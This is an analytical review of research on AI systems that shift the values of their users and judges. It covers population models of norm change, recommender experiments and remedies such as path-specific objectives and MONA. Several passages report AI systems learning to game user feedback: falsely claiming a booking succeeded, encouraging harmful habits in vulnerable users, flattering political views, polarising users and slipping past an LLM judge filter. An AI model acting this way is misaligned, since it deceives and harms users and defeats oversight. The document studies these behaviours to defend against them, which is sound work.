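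A developer also has to combine the judgements of people who disagree at the same moment. The paper compares objectives and training methods on the assumption that the system can infer each judge's cognitive state from the data, and that people in the same state react in the same way. If these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a blend of reactions from different people in different states. Carroll and colleagues treat such a blend as a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. They cite a result that, under certain conditions, RLHF combines people's preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each option earns points for its place in each voter's ranking.

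The judges and the users may also be different people. When paid labellers supply the comparisons, the system's direct incentive is to influence the labellers. Users' views may still change, but as a side effect. This gives the public some protection, which a developer removes by also training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The inaction baseline is harder to carry over, because even in the small examples someone has to choose what counts as inaction. For the news feed, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. An assistant that declines to answer the mother's question isn't neutral either, since she may take the refusal as a sign that she shouldn't have asked.

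Once an assistant is in wide use, withholding it from one person no longer shows how she would have developed without it. Her friends, her children's teachers and the journalists she reads still use it, and they influence what she expects others to approve of. People who avoid assistants are a poor comparison, because they probably differed from users to begin with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline can depend on context. For example, an AI tutor might be compared with a human one, which doesn't require imagining a world without AI. But for moral advice the human alternative could be a priest, a sister or an internet forum, and each would move opinion in a different direction.

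The remaining option is to extrapolate a baseline from the years before assistants existed. For Gallup's question on gay and lesbian relations, a baseline extrapolated from 2022 would have missed the fall in 2023 and been wrong by more than eight points. If a regulator had limited an assistant to shifting opinion by two points a year, an error that large would have made it impossible to tell whether the developer had complied.

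## Population models: what personal assistants could do to the pace of norm change

A mathematical model can supply an inaction baseline for a whole society, because its builder can rerun it with the assistants' influence set to zero. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses such a model to study how well people keep up with changing conditions when everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values.

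### Four forces on a user

The model represents a user's values, *V*, as a list of numbers, one for each dimension. The assistant keeps an estimate of them, *M*. The environment, *E*, is the set of values that would serve the user best under present social, technological and ecological conditions. The standard simulation has 1,000 users and 60 dimensions, of which 40 are common to everyone and 20 belong to the user's subgroup. *E* drifts in small steps and sometimes jumps.

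The assistant's estimate is a moving average:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

With a learning rate λ of 0.1, the estimate closes a tenth of its distance from the user's values at each step.

Four forces change the user's values. Random exploration nudges them in no particular direction. Social influence draws them towards the average of the user's neighbours. Individual learning draws them towards *E* with strength *w*, as people learn from experience which values work. Finally, the assistant changes them by α(*M* − *V*).

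*M* averages the user's past values, so this last force always pulls her towards them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" and concede in a footnote that the usage may not be standard. The term can easily mislead, because an assistant that knew its user's values perfectly would ordinarily be called well aligned, but *M* would then equal *V* and the pull would vanish. In this model, α measures how hard the assistant pulls when its picture of the user is out of date. If the mother once told her assistant that reading her son's messages was wrong, and it keeps advising her on that basis, she will be slower to change her mind.

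### The lag behind steady change

Suppose *E* moves at a constant speed *v*. We can ignore random exploration, which averages out, and social influence, which doesn't affect the population's average when everyone faces the same environment. Eventually *V* and *M* also move at speed *v*, each a fixed distance behind.

The estimate moves by λ(*V* − *M*) per step. For this to equal *v*, the estimate must trail the user by *v*/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α*v*/λ per step, and her own learning has to make up for it:

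v = w(E − V) − αv/λ

Solving for the user's distance from the environment gives

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, the results are as follows.

| Pull α | Learning rate λ | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 40 |

The assistant adds a delay of α/(λ*w*) steps, so the delay depends on the ratio of its pull to its learning rate. If an assistant pulls five times as hard but also learns five times as fast, the delay stays the same.

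In every row, people's values lag behind the environment, but they still change as fast as it does, which is also their speed without assistants. The exception is an assistant that never updates its estimate (λ = 0), much like one trained on a person's initial reward. Values then move at only *w*/(α + *w*) of the environment's speed, or a third of it at α = 0.1, and they fall further behind for as long as the environment keeps moving.

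The formula assumes that *E* moves steadily in one direction, but in the simulations it moves at random. Random movement often brings *E* back towards where people still are, so the typical distance is smaller than the formula gives. With random steps of 0.002 and no other noise, it is about 0.006 without an assistant and 0.015 at α = 0.5. The formula is therefore not a lower bound for the random case, although Tomašev and colleagues treat it as one. The assumption of steady movement suits a norm such as the acceptance of same-sex relations, which moved mostly one way for decades.

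### Recovery from a sudden change

The simulations also test sudden shifts. A user's utility falls as her values get further from *E*, and the simulation records how many steps the population needs to regain 90 per cent of its utility before the shift. After a shift of 0.8, recovery took much longer when α was high. When Tomašev and colleagues varied both settings, recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

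They also compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.5 after an extreme shift of 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. The weakly pulled population recovered quickly, but the strongly pulled one, they write, became "trapped in a persistent state of high maladaptation".

The word "trapped" is too strong, because the paper's stability theorem proves that every such displacement eventually dies away. With λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, its equations imply that the gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 31 at α = 0.1 and every 89 at α = 0.5. When the run stops, 120 steps after the shift, about 6 per cent of the gap remains at α = 0.1 and 37 per cent at α = 0.5. A longer run would have shown the second gap closing too, though a delay like this could last a large part of somebody's life.

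### The trust trap

The probability that someone uses the assistant is

P = exp(−γ ‖V − M‖²)

where γ is 5 by default. It depends only on how well the assistant matches the user, so a user and an assistant can both be badly out of date and still suit each other. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

A strong pull deepens the trap because it keeps the user close to the assistant's old picture of her, so she sees less reason to leave. Without noise, the equations imply that after the shift of 1.5, use falls to a low of about 71 per cent when α is 0.1, but only to 94 per cent when α is 0.5.

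Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts, can also hide the mismatch. The paper represents it with an index *s* from 0 to 1 and multiplies the exponent by 1 − *s*, which shrinks the mismatch the user perceives. With *s* = 0.8, the lowest level of use at α = 0.1 rises from 71 to 93 per cent.

However, in this model, how much someone uses the assistant (*P*) has no effect on anyone's values. It determines only how far the assistant acts for the user, and therefore her utility. The assistant's pull on her values (α) stays the same even if *P* drops to zero, so the assistant would go on influencing a user who had deleted it. The equations explain why people might not leave an outdated assistant, but they can't show that leaving would help. Multiplying α by *P* would fix this.

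### Subgroups that lose their own norms

Different communities may need different norms. Take two groups whose best values are +1 and −1, and let each influence the other with strength *w*_soc. In an unchanging environment, the first group settles at

V = w / (w + 2w_soc)

and the second at the corresponding negative value. With both strengths at the default of 0.05, the groups settle at +⅓ and −⅓. As social influence grows, both approach 0, which suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues prove the general version, in which very strong social influence brings everyone to the average of all the groups' optima, and call it normative mode collapse.

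Personal assistants don't contribute to this collapse. When the environment doesn't change, each assistant's estimate comes to match its user and the pull disappears, so the groups end up in the same place whatever α is.

AI does play a role in an extension of the model, which assumes that the developer builds one fixed set of values into every assistant, as companies do when they train models on a written constitution. The estimate *M* then settles between the user's values and the developer's, and its pull on the user never disappears. If the developer's values are neutral, α is 0.1, and the assistant adjusts to the developer's values as fast as to the user's, the two groups settle at ±0.5 even if they never meet, and at ±0.25 if they also influence each other. The extension is closer to current practice than the basic model, since millions of people talk to the same few systems.

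### When people's values move the environment

So far *E* has moved independently of what people think. But laws, schools and employers respond to public opinion, and their responses change which values serve people well. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add a second influence on *E*. It moves at an outside rate *v*₀, set by technology and other external causes, and institutions also draw it towards the population's average values with strength κ. Since people trail behind the environment, this holds it back:

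v = v₀ − κ(E − V)

Inserting the lag from the earlier formula gives

v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the other settings as before, the environment moves at half its outside rate when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. People who learn slowly hold their institutions back even without AI, which accounts for the slowdown at α = 0. At α = 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 increases the pace from a seventh of the outside rate to a third.

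The paper calls this double stagnation. Assistants slow change in their users' views, which slows change in institutions, and the institutions give people less to adapt to. The long rise in Gallup's figure for acceptance of gay or lesbian relations took 21 years. If that was the pace without assistants and opinion followed the model, the same rise would take over 30 years at α = 0.1 and over 70 at α = 0.5.

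Such a slowdown would be hard to notice because people would look well adapted. At α = 0.5, the lag between people and their environment falls from 0.24 to about 0.03, since an environment that has almost stopped changing is easier to follow.

### What the model builds in

The paper's main theorem states that total error rises with every increase in α, and the paper concludes that any fixed positive α adds error. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the assistant's only effect on values is to pull them back, the model includes no benefit from doing so, and error is defined as distance from *E*.

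Calling *E* the best set of values assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive claims and admit that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. Its equations are the same whether a society is abandoning slavery or returning to it. When acceptance of same-sex relations fell by seven points in Gallup's 2023 survey, an assistant that still reflected its users' 2022 values would have slowed the fall. Under the model, that slowing would be maladaptive if *E* had moved with opinion, though many people would call it protection.

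The size of α is also an assumption, and the model has no real time scale. The fastest long-run changes in surveys, about 1.5 percentage points a year, can give a rough one. On a range from −1 to 1, that is 0.03 a year, or 15 steps of 0.002. At that rate, the lags in the table are 16 months without an assistant, 32 months at α = 0.1 and 8 years at α = 0.5. But this sets only the speed at which the environment changes. Nobody has measured α or *w*, and the experiments that the paper cites as evidence of AI's influence mostly show models moving people to new opinions, not back to old ones.

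By the same conversion, the standard run of 10,000 steps represents more than 600 years, during which nobody is born or dies. The paper acknowledges that a fixed population is reasonable only within one generation. Leaving out births and deaths probably exaggerates the slowdown, because generational replacement drives much of the change in some norms, and new adults have no old opinions for an assistant to preserve.

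### An assistant that relaxes its pull

Tomašev and colleagues propose that α should vary:

dα/dt = −η α ‖V − E‖² + κ′(α_target − α)

The first term weakens the pull while the user is far from *E*, and the second restores it once she has caught up. In a simulated sudden change, a constant α of 0.8 kept the user near her old values, while the adaptive version let her move. Lowering α alone left the assistant's estimate out of date, so the assistant pulled her back when α rose again. Raising λ at the same time largely solved this.

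Both adjustments depend on the distance to *E*, which nobody observes. The paper describes the mechanism as an abstraction that would need substitute signals. An assistant that did know *E* could also tell the user what it is, which would be more direct.

One available signal is change in the user herself. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a short window of recent behaviour with a slower moving average and treats a large difference as a sign that preferences have changed. That could help an assistant keep up with a user whose preferences are already changing. It gives little warning when the assistant has kept her preferences from changing, because there is little difference to detect. It also can't tell whether a change is ordinary drift or was induced by the assistant.

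Simply learning faster doesn't require *E*, but it does require an accurate reading of *V*, which the model assumes the assistant has. *STALE* (2026), which studies whether assistants notice that their memories are out of date, points out that users may never announce a change in their circumstances, so the assistant has to infer it from indirect evidence. Moral views are probably harder to infer than a new address or commute. Learning faster also means relying on fewer observations, the same trade-off a developer faces in deciding how many old ratings to keep. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make an assistant oscillate.

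### An assistant that pulls towards its own position

A rival model does not assume that AI pulls people towards their past. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning, and scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the post-improvement test, one of Google's Gemma models shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

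In their population model, each person forms an opinion partly from her own original view and partly from her neighbours' opinions as edited by AI. The edit turns an opinion *x* into

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes its mind.

Small edits add up because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already shifted. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their original view a weight of 0.2, with *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.53, but the population settles at about 0.59, almost three times as far from the starting point.

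Such an AI can speed up norm change or slow it down, depending on whether ν is ahead of public opinion or behind it. Learning more about each user doesn't help either, because ν doesn't come from the user. The evidence for this kind of pull is also better, because Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the bias from real posts. However, how people respond to the edited posts is still an assumption of the model.

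### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Both models leave out the possibility that AI learns from the people it has influenced and passes their opinions on to everyone else. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on other models' output. In the feedback loop the models omit, people still write the training data, but AI has influenced what they write. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown".

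*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the feedback loop between an AI and its users can make a whole population confident of something false. In its model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate a fixed number. Each user makes a noisy measurement at every step. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and announces the result, and each user treats the announcement as independent evidence. But the announcement already includes her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice and becomes too confident. The AI then includes her inflated confidence in its next announcement, which passes it on to the other users.

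Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and *b* the weight that each user gives to the AI's. Each time beliefs pass from users to the AI and back, the confidence inherited from old beliefs is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*ab*. If this factor is greater than 1, inherited confidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so early errors persist and the group settles on a wrong value. If the factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth.

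With 100 users, lock-in requires only that both weights exceed 0.1. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, which would make lock-in almost unavoidable for any popular assistant. Qiu and colleagues note, however, that trust may fall as a group grows. The result also depends heavily on how the AI combines its users' confidence. If it averages that confidence instead of adding it up, *a* is 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in occurs only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Nobody has established whether real training is closer to adding or averaging. The model also excludes norm drift, because the number being estimated never changes, and applying it to ethics requires assuming there is a moral truth that people are trying to measure.

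Their simulation represents opinions as sentences instead of numbers. A hundred agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the group's opinions. Another model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs.

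The prompts partly explain this. They required the authority to choose one existing belief instead of combining several. They also told the agents that the authority had expertise, and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. These rules favour agreement and discourage moderate answers. AI-only populations may also converge more readily than mixed ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only networks lost diversity, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

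Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts mentioned in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and kept those related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts picked at random are far apart in the tree.

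Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper then tested whether the trend bent when the site switched to a new version of a model, on the reasoning that a new version has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches it could test, but for one of them the alternative measures gave no significant result. In an analysis of individual heavy users that controlled for the date and other factors, all six estimates were negative, but only two reached the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.035 and 0.030), and the main measure did not (*p* = 0.07). Neither would survive a strict correction for running six tests.

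A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training data, so a bend in the trend could come from new abilities or a different style of answering. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so if a thousand users all discuss abortion, diversity is low even if they disagree completely. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

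## Training experiments with simulated users

In population models, researchers assume that assistants influence people and work out the consequences. Training experiments test whether a system would learn to influence people without being told to, if doing so raised its reward. Running these experiments on the public would be hard to justify, so the main studies have used programs that simulate users.

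### Recommender systems

The earliest studies concern recommender systems, which choose which articles or videos a person sees and learn from her clicks. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a recommender can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it. If it never observes the later effects of its choices, it can't learn that changing users improves its predictions.

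The experiment used a toy news site with several types of reader. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender picks the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Her interest in the top article's topic then always rises, and readers of her type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network whose only task is to predict clicks.

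Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training. Twenty copies of the recommender learned in parallel, and every ten steps the software replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. Accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. A company does something similar when it trains several recommenders, keeps the one that best retains its audience and builds the next batch from it, though it may not think of this process as training.

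In a simpler test that isolates the cause, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so an agent that cares only about the current round should defect. Ordinary learners almost always did, while those with population-based training often cooperated. Even plain Q-learning with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly sampled cooperation in rounds that earlier cooperation had already made rewarding. A developer therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by setting a short horizon.

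Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. Each of their five simulated users has separate probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts, which start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the "strong left" user. Whenever a user with a political leaning sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender, a Q-learning agent, makes 30 recommendations to each user and earns a point for every click.

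The agent learned a policy with three phases. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mainly showed posts from the opposing side, which she seldom clicked on, and in the second half it mainly showed posts from her own side. An example with invented numbers shows how this can increase total clicks. If the agent shows the strong-left user only left-wing posts and her click probabilities never change, it can expect 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the limit, it could expect 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22 posts, for a total of 17.3. With centrist users, whom the polarisation rule hardly affects, the agent simply showed posts that matched their initial tastes. It used the same three phases on partisan users who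 were not in its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. In a simulator, a developer can check this by training twice, with and without that effect. The paper also compares the trained recommender with a crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks. The two earned similar rewards, and Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies could do about as well. But the crude policy shows each partisan user about three opposing posts by chance, which polarises her too. Part of its reward may come from that polarisation, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

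*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives its simulated users more influence over how their preferences change. A user's preference is a direction on a circle. At each step she moves towards preferences she expects the feed to satisfy, while still giving weight to her present ones. In some regions of the circle users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement there. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, using the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, to maximise total engagement over time. The second got 31 per cent more engagement than the first and drove users into one small region far from where they had started. The first also moved users towards that region, but much less.

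These studies showed that several ordinary algorithms will find and use a way of changing users if the simulator contains one. Researchers who built on them mostly either looked for ways to remove the incentive to change users or replaced the clicks with conversation.

### Language models trained on user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from its users instead of paid labellers. User ratings cost a developer nothing to collect, and OpenAI used them in its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

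The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. After each conversation, another language model took the user's perspective and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The rater was a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three of the four settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They updated the assistant on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired answers. They collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

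In each setting, they arranged for some bad behaviour to earn good ratings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rates highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | Anything but news of an error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky activity | A chat in which she tries the activity and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
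| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it, so it was not limited to one small model.

Real users in a therapy-style conversation would not all reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user in that setting. Vulnerable users rated encouragement highly, and their profiles, which the assistant could read, suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

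The assistant could pick out gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use this preference to tell them apart. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the assistant could distinguish them only by their replies. With equal numbers of each, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

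The way the experiment selects examples may help to explain why so few users had such an effect. Only the top 6.25 per cent of conversations count as thumbs up, so if vulnerable users made up 2 per cent of all users and gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. Training on every rating equally would give them less weight. But real thumbs-up data may be skewed in the same way, because most people never press the button and those who do may be the most enthusiastic.

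### Safety training and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies in these settings. They first mixed standard safety data into every round of training, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour even without the added safety data. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original model.

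Other experiments used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The filter was tested with a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and one version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

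The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and risky-advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, even though in the booking setting it was told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A more capable judge than GPT-4o-mini might catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. A better judge might not solve that problem, because small tendencies in acceptable answers can grow into unacceptable ones over repeated rounds.

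### Changing, misleading and selecting judges

Approval can rise after training for three different reasons, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which one applies. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 100 users approve of how it answers a moral question, and a year later 65 per cent do. The assistant may have *changed* the values of 15 people who used to disapprove. It may have *misled* 15 people, who would withdraw their approval if they knew what it had done. Or it may have *selected* its judges, because 23 of those who disapproved have stopped using it, leaving 50 approving users out of 77.

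A developer could tell these explanations apart with extra data. Giving people the full facts and asking them again would show whether they had been misled. Tracking the same individuals, including those who left, would show whether the change came from who was judging. Any remaining change would be a change in values, although some of it might be ordinary norm drift.

Krueger and colleagues separately measured changes in users' interests and changes in who used their toy news site. The other two recommender studies follow the same users throughout, so selection can't affect their results. Both model changes in users, but Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and a higher probability of clicking could represent any of these.

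The experiments by Williams and colleagues involve much less value change than their results might suggest. None of the four settings has a rule for changing a user's values. The booking assistant misleads users who want a ticket throughout. In the therapy and political settings, the simulated users are ready to approve from the start, and the assistant only has to recognise what each one wants to hear. This is closest to selection, because training picks out the users who approve most strongly as examples, although no users leave. The risky-advice setting comes closest to changing the judge. The assistant influences what the user does, and she gives better ratings because the experimenters decided that she would enjoy doing it.

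The researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting changes to people. They add that one could still describe it mathematically as a change in the user's reward function, since a cognitive state in a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) includes beliefs and moods as well as values.

The difference matters for the objection from change. Misleading a judge is compatible with the view that morality is a fixed decision problem, because her standard stays the same and only the measurement goes wrong. Selection also leaves each judge's standard unchanged, but it raises the question of whose standards should count. The reward depends on what the system did only when judges' values change.

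### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

Most of the proposed remedies are for systems that change their judges. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

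If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. An agent that learns this way may act against every goal it could end up with. Suppose the child loses 2 points for asking the mother. A would-be banker would then get 8 by asking her and 10 by asking the father, and a would-be doctor would get −1 and 1. Asking the father is better for both. But the child compares the 8 points for asking the mother and becoming a banker with the 1 point for asking the father and becoming a doctor, and so asks the mother.

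A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities. An agent can still manipulate its reward in some unriggable processes. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its own side loses. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap it can earn the point by losing on purpose.

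The strongest condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. It also offers a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Broadly, the agent has to learn what the answer would have been under some fixed course of action that it doesn't control. The paper illustrates this method with Q-learning experiments on a gridworld version of the career example.

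It is hard to find a suitable fact for moral approval. One candidate is what the judges thought before the system arrived, but using it forever would lead to lock-in. Another is what they would think today without the system, but that requires the inaction baseline, which nobody observes. Recommenders have a further problem, according to Kasirzadeh and Evans. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that people's hidden preferences don't affect the states the agent observes, but a recommender has to observe clicks to learn anything, and clicks depend on preferences it may already have changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans think scoring recommendations against a separate model of the user's tastes is more promising, but a user who became interested in politics by herself would still get very little political content until somebody updated the model.

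### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that lets the person change but doesn't reward the agent for the change. The paper divides the state into an ordinary part *S* and a "delicate" part *Z*, such as a user's political beliefs. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to say which of its values are good and if deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

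The agent scores a possible action *a* by asking how much reward it would bring if *Z* developed as it would have done under a default action *ā*:

score(a) = expected reward after a, with Z set to the values it would take after ā

An action can still earn reward through *S*, but not by changing *Z*. In the invented example of the strong-left user, suppose her tastes stay the same under the default. The agent then scores the polarising plan as if she kept her original 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing posts. Under that scoring, eight right-wing posts and 22 left-wing ones earn 0.8 + 8.8 = 9.6 clicks. Showing her left-wing posts throughout earns 12, so the agent no longer has a reason to polarise her. The company loses the 5.3 extra clicks that manipulation would have earned. The agent also gets no credit for changing someone in a way she would welcome.

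An agent with no incentive to influence people may still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think independently and are subject to many influences. The assumption looks doubtful on the toy news site where they tested their approach. A reader's interest in a topic rises there whenever she sees an article about it, so a recommender that serves each reader her favourite topic will narrow her interests, even though it gains nothing by doing so.

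The score is also hard to calculate. Experiments alone can't determine it, except for effects within a single step, because nobody can observe a person who has received one recommendation while her beliefs develop as if she had received another. A developer therefore needs a causal model of how people change, and the system's safety depends on that model.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

A developer can also penalise a system for influencing users, instead of removing its incentive to do so. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues scored each item a user chose by her preferences at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences she would have had with a recommender that chose at random. Their penalised recommenders maximise the equally weighted sum of the three scores. A recommender that greatly changes users' preferences scores poorly on the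 last two, because users whose preferences it had not changed would dislike what it shows.

These are the average totals per simulated user.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

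The penalty worked as intended for the long-horizon recommender. Without it, users ended up with items that their earlier selves would mostly have disliked. When the penalty was added, the recommended items scored well by all three standards, and users' preferences stayed closer to their starting point. Engagement (the first column of figures) fell by 30 per cent, which few companies would consider slight, as the paper does. The short-horizon recommender gained engagement from the penalty, which suggests that its original policy was poor even at producing engagement.

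The comparison favours the penalised recommenders, because the researchers judged all the recommenders by the sum that the penalised ones were trained to maximise. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them as they are, since people should be free to respond to good arguments. A penalty based on initial preferences discourages changes of that kind. The natural baseline, which uses a random feed, is meant to correct for this, but in these simulations the random feed itself moved users towards the opposite region from the one the trained recommenders favoured. The equivalent for an assistant that gives moral advice would be an assistant that gave random verdicts, which would also influence people.

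### Short horizons with foresighted approval

A system that optimises only the next step can't learn to sacrifice clicks now for more compliant users later, but it can't learn useful long-term plans either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of planning by leaving the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on the discounted total of all the rewards that follow it. *MONA* trains it on the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of the action, given in advance of the later results:

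r₀ + approval(s₀, a₀)

The polarising recommender shows how this could help. Q-learning credits a right-wing post with all the left-wing clicks it later makes possible. Under *MONA*, the post's reward is its own small chance of a click plus the overseer's approval. Training therefore gives the recommender no incentive to show the post unless the overseer thinks polarising the user is a good idea. This also prevents the recommender from discovering a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise the value of the early steps.

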